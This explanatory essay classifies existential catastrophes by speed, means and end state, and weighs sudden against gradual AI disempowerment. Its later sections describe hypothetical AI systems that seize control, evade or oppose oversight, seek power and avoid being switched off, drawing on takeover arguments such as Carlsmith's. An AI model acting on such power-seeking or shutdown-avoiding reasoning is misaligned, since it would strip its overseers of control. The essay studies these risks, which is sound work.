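# Violent, sudden and gradual existential catastrophes: how they are classified and which deserve priority

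## What counts as an existential catastrophe, and how such outcomes differ

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that ends humanity or permanently and drastically reduces what it could become. Human extinction is the clearest case. Writers also include a collapse of civilisation from which nobody ever rebuilds and a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. The causes usually proposed are nuclear war, engineered disease, climate change, asteroids and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). An existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe, although many authors use "risk" for both. In *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, the research group Convergence Analysis asks them to keep the two terms separate.

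Existential catastrophes can differ greatly. An asteroid impact could kill everyone. A society could also hand its decisions to machines over some years, with nobody hurt, and then find that it could not take them back. Researchers disagree about which sort deserves more effort, partly because they use "violent", "sudden" and "gradual" to answer several different questions at once.

### Bostrom's definition and his grid

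*Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Most later definitions derive from this one.

Bostrom reached this by sorting risks along two dimensions, scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk: a single person, a local population, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly the outcome would affect its members. An endurable outcome may destroy a great deal, but the victims can recover or find ways to cope. A terminal outcome annihilates them or cripples them irreversibly, taking away most of their chance of living as they would wish. People can survive a terminal outcome; Bostrom's examples for one person include severe permanent brain injury and a lifetime in prison.

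| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential catastrophe |

Only the bottom right cell is existential. A world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years both fall outside it, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Bostrom calls both extremely horrible and adds that they could be locally terminal for persecuted peoples.

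In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom begins his case for the importance of recovery with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second would prevent all future human history. Bostrom calculates that at least 10<sup>16</sup> more human lives of normal length could follow if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. This figure matters only to someone who values future lives as much as present ones, an assumption Bostrom states explicitly.

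*Calamity Theory*, in the chapter *Endgame Philosophy*, objects to this step on the grounds that the scheme puts genocide, and even violence on a planetary scale, in a lesser category. That is a fair description of the grid, and Bostrom's language in 2002 made it sound worse. He wrote that, from the standpoint of humankind as a whole, the world wars and the great epidemics were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Still, the objection is stronger against his ranking of disasters than against his classification. The grid classifies disasters by whether humanity could recover from them, which is a question of fact. The ranking adds a moral claim, that an unrecoverable disaster is more serious than any recoverable one of equal probability, and a reader can reject that claim while still using the classification.

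### How permanent is "permanently"?

The word needs some slack. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but which a resistance has about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing. The best possible future is still possible, so on a strict reading humanity has kept its whole potential. Greaves thinks the case should count as an existential catastrophe anyway. She suggests measuring the loss in expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. In one of her formal versions, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

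$$E[V] - E[V \mid C] > \alpha\,(E[V] - E[V \mid X])$$

where V is value, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. She mentions 90 per cent, and would accept 50. The left side is what C costs. The right side is a large part of what extinction would cost.

Suppose, for illustration, that the future has an expected value of 100 units today and would be worth 0 after extinction. A lasting dictatorship would be worth 2, and overthrowing it would restore the full 100. If the dictators take power and have a 1% chance of being overthrown, the expected value is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100, or about 3. The takeover therefore removes about 97 of the 100 units, which meets even the stricter threshold despite the chance of overthrow.

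A second case leads Greaves to refine the formula. In this case, a dictatorship takes over the world with the help of AI that makes its rule unbreakable, but only the inner circle knows this, and everyone else still hopes the regime will fall. If the public later learned the truth, they would expect a much worse future, and under the formula above the discovery itself would count as a catastrophe. Greaves prefers a calculation that counts only what an event causes, under which the catastrophe was the takeover and the discovery only revealed it.

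Her example illustrates two recurring ideas. Lock-in is a state of society that the people living in it can no longer change. The point of no return is the moment after which nobody can realistically avoid that end state, and as her resistance movement shows, it can pass without anyone outside a small circle noticing. Official definitions also distinguish between costly and impossible recovery. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, whose definition *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. In Bostrom's terms, an extremely costly recovery is still an endurable outcome, and loss of control can amount to lock-in only if recovery is impossible.

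A locked-in condition can be an existential catastrophe without being worse than the present. Convergence Analysis notes that Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), would count permanently giving up all further technology. He compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child, where nobody suffers at the time but the loss is enormous.

### Speed, means and end state

Existential catastrophes can be classified separately by how fast they happen, how people lose their lives or their control, and what lasting condition they leave behind.

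That lasting condition is the end state. Ord distinguishes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, a division that the EA Forum's entry *existential catastrophe* reproduces. For AI in particular, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, replace dystopia with permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses all meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it, possibly while people stay alive and prosperous. They keep these end states apart from the mechanisms that might lead there, and the separation is useful as a check on loose argument. Evidence that AI could wreck financial markets or start a war does not show that it could cause extinction, since human populations are scattered over the globe and some would probably adapt. Disempowerment might need no disaster at all. (Bostrom's own four categories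 of 2002, which he named bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, sort partly by speed and partly by end state.)

A catastrophe is violent if people lose control or their lives through deliberate killing, injury or the threat of either. A catastrophe can be deadly without being violent. For example, an asteroid between 3 and 10 kilometres across, which Bostrom thinks is probably the size needed to cause extinction, could kill everyone without any deliberate attack.

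People can also starve without an attacker. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe an economy in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Output keeps growing while people become unable to afford necessities. They call this absolute disempowerment, in contrast to relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable and lose only their share of influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the same path, from AI that displaces workers to people who cannot pay for what they need to survive, and classifies the whole sequence as unintentional. A takeover can also be violent without killing anyone, as when officers seize power by pointing guns at a cabinet and never fire.

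The best-known AI catastrophe is a takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans against human wishes, usually quickly and in coordination. Whether a system would attempt this depends heavily on its alignment, the degree to which it does what the people responsible for it want. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the term to economies and states, which they consider aligned to the extent that they give people what they want. A trading program might therefore be perfectly aligned with its owner while the economy it operates in becomes less aligned, serving people less and less.

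Takeover is only one way to lose control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) recounts that the International AI Safety Report separates active loss of control, in which AI systems evade or oppose human oversight, from passive loss, in which people delegate important decisions because they trust the systems or because competition leaves them little choice. This distinction concerns how control is lost, so it doesn't determine whether the loss is violent or sudden. An AI system can actively deceive its overseers without injuring anyone, and a panicked industry could delegate many decisions within a few months. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humans can lose control without AI gaining it if there is enough disruption.

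### Four meanings of "fast"

The literature has no agreed timescale for fast and slow transitions. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) defines a fast transition as one that takes minutes to a couple of weeks, and a slow one as months to years. On that scale, a loss of human influence over five years is slow, even though five years is only about the length of one parliament. Disempowerment is called "gradual" in contrast to an overnight takeover, but it might still take only a few years.

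A further problem is that speed can refer to at least four different stretches of time. All-out nuclear war, the standard example of a sudden catastrophe, is sudden in only some of these senses.

The first is onset, the time the harm takes to begin. Missiles travel between continents in about half an hour, so few disasters have a faster onset than a missile attack.

The time to the point of no return is much harder to judge. Bostrom was not sure that such a war would exterminate humankind, because scientists did not understand its effects on the climate well and survivors might live on in stone-age conditions. If their descendants rebuilt civilization, the war would have been endurable and there would have been no point of no return. But he also suggested that modern society may have used up too much of the easily mined coal, oil and minerals for them to rebuild. In that case, the point of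 no return may have been the first day of the war, or generations later, when the last useful technical knowledge disappeared.

The time to the end state can be longer still. A remnant population might dwindle for centuries before the last person died.

Finally, catastrophes differ in warning time, the time between the first recognisable sign and the point of no return. The world has had decades of warning that a nuclear war could happen, but it might have only minutes of warning of a particular launch.

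Of the four, the time to the point of no return matters most for anyone who wants to prevent the outcome. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues for dating AI takeover to the day when those trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to do so. That may be years before the day people usually picture, when AI systems hold firm political control and give humans orders. In one of his examples, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks every attempt to slow down, so it is already too late even though no AI system rules yet. Ord likewise dates a climate catastrophe to the point of no return, since the damage itself may come much later. The last chance to deflect an asteroid also passes before it hits.

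Kokotajlo concedes that influence might be lost gradually over several years rather than on a single day. In that case, the point of no return is a convenient marker within a gradual decline, and two careful observers could place it years apart.

Sudden and gradual catastrophes are therefore better distinguished by whether society could correct course while the loss is under way than by a fixed number of weeks or years. A catastrophe is sudden if the decisive loss happens too fast for society to correct course, and gradual if the loss builds up through many steps, none of them decisive alone.

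### Speed and means combined

With speed and means apart, four combinations are possible.

| | Violent | Non-violent |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | All-out nuclear war | A bloodless seizure of control |
| **Gradual** | A slow conquest | Loss of influence through delegation |

Nuclear war needs little comment, except that it belongs in the table only on the assumption that humanity never recovers.

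Bostrom's 2002 paper contains a possible example of the bloodless seizure. An upload (a human mind copied from a brain to a computer) finds a way to make itself smarter, the smarter version improves itself again, and soon it is far beyond everybody else. It might then stop others from following, and the future would reflect one person's preferences. Bostrom doesn't say how the upload would stop them. The example fits this category only if superior skill and technology were enough, without killing or threats.

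The slow conquest also comes from Bostrom. He imagines a distant future in which humanity has spread between galaxies and meets a hostile civilisation with better technology. The attack is violent, but conquest takes a very long time because the territory is so large. He saw no reason to work on this now. A less remote example in the same cell would be a regime that subdued one country after another over several decades and could then never be dislodged.

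Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which people lose influence by delegating to AI. Companies, officials and consumers let AI do more and more because it does the work better or more cheaply, until people can no longer command resources or change outcomes. This happens without any attack, and each step may look sensible for a long time.

Recent arguments about AI mostly compare scenarios from opposite corners of this table. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes gradual disempowerment as a new class of scenario and contrasts it with older accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control. Such scenarios differ in speed and usually also in means, so a reader who finds the gradual one less alarming may be responding to the absence of an attacker rather than to the pace. Some scenarios also fit more than one row. *Dimensional Characterization* includes under gradual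 loss of control a case in which small disruptions wear down society's resilience for years, until one critical event brings on the catastrophe. That last stage could be over in days.

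## How existential risks have been classified since 2002

In 2002, Bostrom divided existential risks into four categories and put several of his own examples in more than one. Later writers mostly avoided this overlap by sorting risks on a single basis, some by end state and others by the chain of causes that leads there. But most of their lists no longer show whether a catastrophe takes a week or fifty years.

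### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Three of Bostrom's four definitions refer to posthumanity, a future stage at which people or their successors have far greater abilities than people have today. He counted reaching that stage as part of humanity's potential, so a population that lived well but never got there would still have suffered an existential catastrophe.

A bang is a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out all intelligent life that originated on Earth. Bostrom listed the bangs roughly from most to least probable and offered the order as a tentative basis for discussion. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, for example the release of self-replicating robots the size of bacteria that eat or poison the biosphere. Nuclear war came second, followed by the possibility that the world is a computer simulation whose operators shut it down,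 a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), and engineered viruses. Asteroids and runaway global warming were at the bottom.

In a crunch, humans survive but never reach posthumanity. The survivors of a collapse might fail to rebuild, or a religious or ecological movement might take over the world, halt technology and use surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. The technology needed to reach posthumanity might also prove too difficult to develop. Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than a bang and advised readers not to let it dominate their thinking. He would have reconsidered it if technological and economic development had slowed substantially.

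A shriek is a posthuman future that realises only a narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. Besides the self-improving upload described earlier, Bostrom's examples are a superintelligence that takes over and pursues faulty goals, and a repressive world regime, which a small group might establish if it controlled the first superintelligence. He gave shrieks substantial probability. He also admitted that nobody can identify them without deciding what is desirable, a question he left open. For example, if a good future has to include most of the people alive now, even a smooth transition that took eighty years would be a shriek, unless medicine or cryonics kept those people from dying first.

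In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but then changes gradually and irrevocably until almost nothing people value remains. One of Bostrom's two examples is the slow alien conquest already mentioned. In the other, evolution erodes the civilisation's values. He considered this a serious concern for long-term strategy.

Bostrom's argument about evolution anticipated much of the later work on gradual disempowerment. Human evolution is slow because people take at least fifteen years or so to reproduce. Uploads and AI systems could copy themselves almost instantly, so selection among them would be much faster. Some, which Bostrom calls "hobbyists", would spend part of their resources on activities they valued but which earned them nothing. Competitors that put everything into growth would outgrow them. The activities that survived might be worthless by present standards, and perhaps no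 conscious being would carry them out.

Bostrom then distinguishes two ways of losing this competition. If property rights were almost perfectly secure, hobbyists would keep what they owned while their share of the total shrank. Suppose hobbyists start with half of all wealth and grow 2% richer each year, while everyone else grows 4% richer. After a century, the hobbyists are about seven times richer but own only an eighth of the total. Without secure property rights, more efficient rivals would take the hobbyists' resources, and the hobbyists would die out. Kulveit and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment.

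Taxing the non-hobbyists could protect the hobbyists, but a society without the tax would outgrow those that had it. Bostrom therefore thought that the only safeguard might be a single agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. He presented all this as a suggestive narrative. An obvious objection is that evolution has already produced creatures that play. He replied that play survived because it was useful to them, and that nothing guarantees that the activities useful in future will also be valuable.

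He considers the scenario urgent because the competition might be impossible to stop once it had begun. Choices made in the near term could therefore decide the outcome, even though the erosion itself might take a very long time.

### Where speed and end state get mixed up

Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence among both the bangs and the shrieks. In the bang, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In the shriek, it takes over and carries out the wrong goals. The programming error and the speed could be the same in both cases, but the worlds that remain are different.

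This is consistent, because one cause can have several outcomes. Nuclear war can likewise be a bang if everyone dies or a crunch if the survivors never rebuild. But if the categories describe outcomes, the definition of a bang should not include suddenness.

Bostrom classifies the aliens' violent attack as a whimper only because it would be slow. His treatment of physics disasters shows more clearly why this is odd. He considers the possibility that a high-energy experiment could tip empty space into a state of lower energy, creating a bubble of destruction that expands at the speed of light. He would call this a bang if human physicists caused it but a whimper if aliens did it to an intergalactic civilisation, even though the bubble would expand at the same speed and only the size of the civilisation destroyed would differ.

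Some catastrophes fit none of Bostrom's categories. If humanity dwindled to extinction over three centuries because people had too few children, the extinction would be too slow to be a bang, and it could be a whimper only if a posthuman civilisation had arisen first. Bostrom mentioned a gradual loss of fertility among the hazards he thought too unlikely to include in his list of bangs, but his definition of a bang would have excluded it anyway.

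The gap matters more for AI. Whimpers are the only category that Bostrom defined as gradual, and they begin with a posthuman civilisation. Suppose people much like those alive today hand control of their economy and government to machines piece by piece. This is a shriek or a whimper if the resulting society counts as posthuman, and a crunch if it doesn't. Anyone who followed Bostrom's ranking would have given a crunch little attention.

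### Sorting by end state alone

In his 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom replaced his four categories from 2002 with four based on technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but then permanently loses them.

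The new categories resolve most of the puzzles because they follow the order in which things happen. To classify a catastrophe, a reader needs to know only how far humanity had got and what became of it afterwards. The alien conquest is subsequent ruination whether it takes a day or a million years. The species that slowly dwindles away still counts as extinct. A nuclear war is extinction if it kills everybody and permanent stagnation if the survivors never recover.

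The drawback is that the definitions no longer include "relatively sudden" and "gradually". An asteroid impact and three centuries of falling birth rates now have the same label, although a government would need years of preparation for the impact and could change course many times during the decline. The evolutionary whimper is the worst affected. It is now classed as flawed realisation or subsequent ruination, depending on when the decay starts, and neither name reflects Bostrom's warning that the time to act may come long before any visible harm.

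Ord's classification in *The Precipice* is simpler still, with three end states: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. He divides dystopias further by whether nobody wants them, a few people want them and impose them on the rest, or most of the inhabitants want them. The first kind can arise gradually, since competition can drive a society into a condition that none of its members chose. But a dictator's coup and a long drift can both end in unrecoverable dystopia. Aird leaves Ord's division off his list in *Collection of ways of classifying existential risk pathways/mechanisms* because the type of catastrophe is separate from the path to it.

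Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, tried instead to repair the grid of scope and intensity. By 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković had added "transgenerational" as a fourth degree of scope, after personal, local and global. Torres objected that the first three describe how many people a risk affects at one time, while the fourth describes how long its effects last. The grid therefore has no place for a survivable mutation that one person passes on to all their descendants, which is both personal and transgenerational. The grid also classes some conditions that people survive as "terminal", and its new "imperceptible" column is separate from "endurable", although a barely noticeable harm is also endurable.

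Torres's replacement has three scales: how many people the event affects at one time, how many generations it affects, and whether those affected survive. On these scales, a nuclear war that kills everyone and a permanent worldwide tyranny are both global and transgenerational, but the war is terminal and the tyranny endurable. Torres argues that the tyranny might be as bad as extinction, because it too could prevent any worthwhile future.

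Torres's classification makes outcomes easier to compare and gives survivable catastrophes a clear position. But its time scale measures how long the effects last, not how quickly they arrive. Torres gives the same position to a totalitarian regime, which could seize power overnight, and to a decline in human intelligence that would take many generations.

### Sorting by causal path

Classifying catastrophes by their end states is of limited help in preventing them. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, make this point about Ord's estimates, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about 1 in 6, including roughly 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. These figures don't show how a pandemic would kill everyone, or what else would have to fail. Sundaram and Mani prefer classifications of causes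 and processes because these show where somebody could intervene.

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks each catastrophe into a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure worldwide, and the reasons people neither prevented nor contained it. A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Examples range from the cells of the body to the food supply. In the paper's asteroid scenario, nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid, dust from the impact spreads through the atmosphere, and the loss of sunlight ruins harvests for longer than the world can cope with.

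Failures can also spread through human networks such as air travel, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses and computer worms. The human causes range from one person's poor judgement to disputes between states. Identifying these causes can separate cases that look alike but call for different policies, such as a pandemic that follows years of underspending on veterinary surveillance and one that starts with a laboratory leak.

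The scheme is most useful for finding measures that work against several dangers. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war could all block sunlight, so a way to produce food without sunlight would help with all three. Avin and colleagues add that this doesn't make it the best investment, since cost, effectiveness and probability matter too.

In principle, the scheme can include slow processes. Ecosystem collapse is one of the eight sample scenarios. Another example is Easter Island, where Avin and colleagues say people cut down so many palms that their food system eventually failed, though archaeologists dispute that history. But the scheme doesn't record how long a failure takes, and it covers catastrophes that kill a large share of the population. AI appears among the eight scenarios only as a weapon. A society that fed everyone but ignored what they wanted would be hard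 to classify unless people's control over their institutions counted as a critical system.

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg classify catastrophes by how they start, how they become global and how they reach the last survivors. Each stage has a corresponding layer of defence: prevention, response and resilience. Aird considers this probably the most useful of the pathway schemes.

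For the start of a catastrophe they separate natural risks, such as asteroids, from those that people create. The latter depend on how many people take part and on what those people know and intend:

| | Few people take part | Many people take part |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody foresees the harm | Unseen risk, such as an unknown danger of a new technology | Latent risk, such as burning fossil fuels before anyone understood the effect on the climate |
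| People foresee the harm but don't intend it | Accident risk, such as the escape of an engineered pathogen | Commons risk, such as failure to act together on global warming |
| People intend the harm | Malicious risk, such as extreme terrorism | Conflict risk, such as war |

They draw the line between few and many at somewhere around a hundred thousand to a million people.

Risks are then classified by how their damage grows. A risk is "large" if its effects are already huge when people can first react. Otherwise the damage must grow, either in a few big steps (leverage) or in many moderate ones (cascading). A virus released by terrorists is malicious in origin and cascading in growth, and it reaches the last survivors by spreading from person to person.

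All three layers of defence matter because extinction requires each of them to fail. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of starting, a 10% chance of becoming global if it starts, and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it becomes global. The chance of extinction is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, and halving any of the three probabilities halves it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in every layer, because neglecting one means missing cheap improvements.

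The latent and commons categories describe well how gradual catastrophes begin. Millions of people can take part in a harmful process because its effects are delayed, or because no one gains by stopping alone. The cascading category is a less reliable guide to speed because it is based on the number of steps, regardless of how long they take. A computer worm, for example, can spread in a great many steps within an hour. The response layer works only if people recognise the harm, and in a slow loss of influence, people may also be losing influence over the institutions that ought to respond. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues partly allow for this by discussing conditions, such as bad global governance, that weaken the defences without causing extinction themselves. However, their scheme explicitly excludes existential catastrophes other than extinction.

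### A decision tree for events that kill everyone

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* to answer people who ask how AI could cause human extinction. The taxonomy covers scenarios in which all or almost all humans die, and sorts them by who, if anyone, intended to kill. The first branch contains cases in which nobody did. The next four contain cases in which the intent lay with states, other institutions such as companies, individuals, and AI itself, in that order. Each scenario goes into the first branch that fits, so none is counted twice. The order of the branches does not reflect their probability.

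Each branch has an example scenario. In the scenario for states, governments program drone fleets to retaliate automatically whenever an enemy crosses a line, and small incidents escalate until the drones have killed almost everyone. In the scenario for institutions, a robotics company at war with its own government releases a pathogen, hoping to bargain with a vaccine that only its employees have. The individuals include people who grew used to committing atrocities in simulated worlds. A catastrophe belongs in these branches even if the perpetrators intended to kill only some people, as long as nearly everyone dies as a result.

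In the story for the unintentional branch, humans gradually lose influence. AI systems take over business correspondence, household robots become common, and some countries grant them legal rights. Robots then become the main producers and consumers, and humans end up as a minority of voters. Solar panels and other machine infrastructure replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve. The story begins in 2026 and has robots overtaking human workers from 2030, so it is gradual only compared with a coup. Machines also kill the humans who try to regain control by force, but those killings come late and do not start the process.

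This tree's first branch is a gradual story, which gives gradual outcomes more prominence than they have in most lists of AI disasters. But Critch and Tsimerman exclude extinction through falling birth rates, on the grounds that mass killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case the omission is a moral or conceptual failing. They also have no branch for outcomes in which people lose all influence but survive.

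### One loss of control under each scheme

The recent scheme in *Dimensional Characterization* still distinguishes risks by speed, listing sudden and gradual loss of control to AI separately. It describes each on seven dimensions, including intent, the number of agents and whether the causal path is linear, though speed is not one of them. The sudden risk involves one capable AI agent and a direct path to harm, while the gradual one involves many agents whose interactions weaken society.

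The paper's historical parallels show that a loss of control can be classed as gradual even when the event it leads to is fast. Its example of sudden loss is the Chilean coup of 1973. Its example of gradual loss is the Flash Crash of 2010, in which American share prices collapsed and rebounded in less than half an hour. It counts as gradual because traders had spent years handing decisions to algorithms before the market fell. The distinction still has practical value because the two kinds of loss call for different remedies. Developers could halt work on a dangerous system to prevent a sudden loss, but the widely useful systems behind a gradual one are hard to restrict, and most of the work would fall to those who manage their spread through society.

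Two hypothetical scenarios show how the other schemes treat speed. Both end with AI systems running the world while people live in comfort, with no influence and no way of regaining it. In the first, an AI system seizes control in a week. In the second, people hand over decisions gradually over twenty years. None of these writers classified the two scenarios, so the entries apply their definitions to them.

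| Scheme | Control lost in a week | Control lost over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Shriek | Whimper if a posthuman civilisation already exists, otherwise shriek or crunch |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Flawed realisation, or permanent stagnation if technology never matures | The same |
| Ord | Unrecoverable dystopia | The same |
| Torres | Global, transgenerational, endurable | The same |
| Avin and colleagues | Outside the scope, since there is no mass death | The same |
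| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Unseen or accident risk, growing by leverage; outside the scope at the last stage | Latent or commons risk, cascading; outside the scope at the last stage |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Outside the scope, since nobody dies | The same |
| *Dimensional Characterization* | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |

Five of the eight schemes put both versions under the same entry. Ord does this deliberately, as does Bostrom in 2013, and it does no harm as long as nobody uses their categories to decide when to act. It is a more serious limitation in a classification of causes, which readers use to find places to intervene.

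If everyone died in both versions, the decision tree would separate them only by intent. An AI system that set out to kill people would go in the last branch, and a famine caused by two decades of neglect would go in the first. Bostrom's calculating device would also go in the first branch if it killed people only as a side effect, however quickly it worked.

Definitions can also exclude slow catastrophes from classification. Sundaram and Mani call a widely accepted definition of global catastrophic biological risks biased towards suddenness, because it covers only events that could lead to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster". Researchers at their centre in Cambridge have examined whether a contagious chronic disease could also count as such a risk.

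## The case for putting sudden catastrophe first

People who put sudden catastrophe first often start from how societies make dangerous technology safe. When a plane crashes, investigators find the cause and engineers build safer planes. This works only if early accidents leave most of the world intact and people have time to learn from them. A sudden existential catastrophe would meet neither condition. It might also come without usable warning, and it would end humanity's chance to deal with every slower problem.

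### No second chance

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) thinks a failure involving power-seeking AI systems would be more like an engineered virus escaping from a laboratory than a bridge collapsing. The harm from a collapsed bridge is limited and local, whereas an escaped virus becomes harder to contain as it spreads. If a virus had a significant chance of killing almost everyone, he argues, the building that stored it would have to be far safer than nearly anything people build today, and should be able to survive a nuclear attack, for instance. He finds the safety record of high-security laboratories and nuclear weapons sites far from comforting.

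Grey and Segerie (2025) conclude in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that existential risks call for prevention, since nobody can learn from such a failure afterwards. This is also true of slow catastrophes once they are complete, but people may still be able to correct course while one is under way.

An earlier risk is more urgent than a later one, but it isn't more important to the final outcome just because it comes earlier. Suppose the world faces a 10% chance of a sudden catastrophe this decade and, if it survives, a 10% chance of a gradual one later. Its chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Removing either risk would raise this to 90%. The sudden risk is more urgent because work on it is useless after the event, while work on the gradual risk may be able to wait, depending on when the gradual loss passes its point of no return.

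### Nuclear war and engineered pandemics

Outside AI, the usual examples of sudden catastrophe are nuclear war and engineered disease. Grey and Segerie list both among the catastrophes that allow eventual recovery, along with the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the influenza of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people. They add that a collapse with no recovery is possible but extremely unlikely. One reason is that even a disaster that killed 99.9% of eight billion people would leave eight million survivors.

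The explosions in a nuclear war would not reach everyone, so the war could cause human extinction mainly through smoke from burning cities, which might block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. The darkness would have to last until people in every region had run out of stored food, fish and all other sources of nutrition. If some people survived, the war would be an existential catastrophe only if they could never rebuild, a possibility that Bostrom could not rule out.

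To cause extinction directly, a pandemic would have to reach people on remote islands, at polar research stations and on ships at sea, and kill nearly everyone it infected. It could also cause extinction indirectly, if so many farmers, engineers and power station workers died that the survivors could not keep themselves alive. Pandemics are less sudden than nuclear war. A disease takes weeks or months to travel round the world, which gives governments time to close borders and laboratories time to work on vaccines. Only a very fast or long-undetected outbreak would leave society no time to respond.

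Survivors of either disaster would have one advantage, because nothing would be looking for them. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI system whose goals conflict with ours might actively resist every attempt to stop it. This is the main reason AI takeover has become the leading example of a sudden catastrophe with no recovery.

### The takeover argument, step by step

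Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divides the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what they could gain from power.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
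4. Some of the deployed systems do seek power, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

He gave the first three claims probabilities of 65%, 80% and 40%, each assuming the earlier ones are true, so the probability that all three are true is about 21%. His overall estimate in 2021 was about 5%, so he must have given the last three claims together roughly one chance in four if the first three are true. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

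In *Risks From power-seeking AI Systems*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Fenwick and Qureshi (2025) make a more recent case with similar main steps. They argue that people will probably build advanced AI with long-term goals, that such systems may be inclined to seek power, and that these systems could disempower humanity. 80,000 Hours thinks evidence from recent AI systems gives these concerns some support, but calls that support "far from definitive".

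Carlsmith's argument requires only that a system outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. He gives a 20% chance that there will be no strong incentive to build systems that plan and understand power, mainly because collections of specialised programs might do the same work.

Carlsmith illustrates the incentives with an imaginary species of chimpanzee that scientists have engineered to be cleverer than humans. The scientists keep the animals in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, win elections for their users and plan military campaigns, but they don't care about people and would take power if that brought them more food. He thinks it would become increasingly hard to leave them in the laboratory. During a pandemic,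 somebody would want the vaccine, and politicians who refused to use the chimpanzees would lose to those who used them.

Developers have to specify the goals they want a system to pursue, which is difficult because human wishes are complicated and sometimes inconsistent. They also have to make sure that the system still pursues those goals in situations unlike its training. With current methods, they search for a system that scores well on some measure of behaviour rather than writing the goals in directly, and they often understand little about how it achieves the score. A system could therefore do well in training for reasons that later lead it to pursue something other than what they intended.

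The risk grows with the number of developers. If ten groups can each build a dangerous system, and each has a 90% chance of giving its system the right goals, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35%. This calculation assumes that their successes are independent, which is too pessimistic if one good alignment method would work for everyone. But Carlsmith expects the groups to differ in caution, and thinks competition could push the careful ones to take more risks.

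A system with the wrong goals is not necessarily dangerous, so those who make this argument have to explain why it would seek power. They usually appeal to what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Money, computing capacity and protection from being switched off help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would have reason to seek them. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could make more of them if nobody could stop it.

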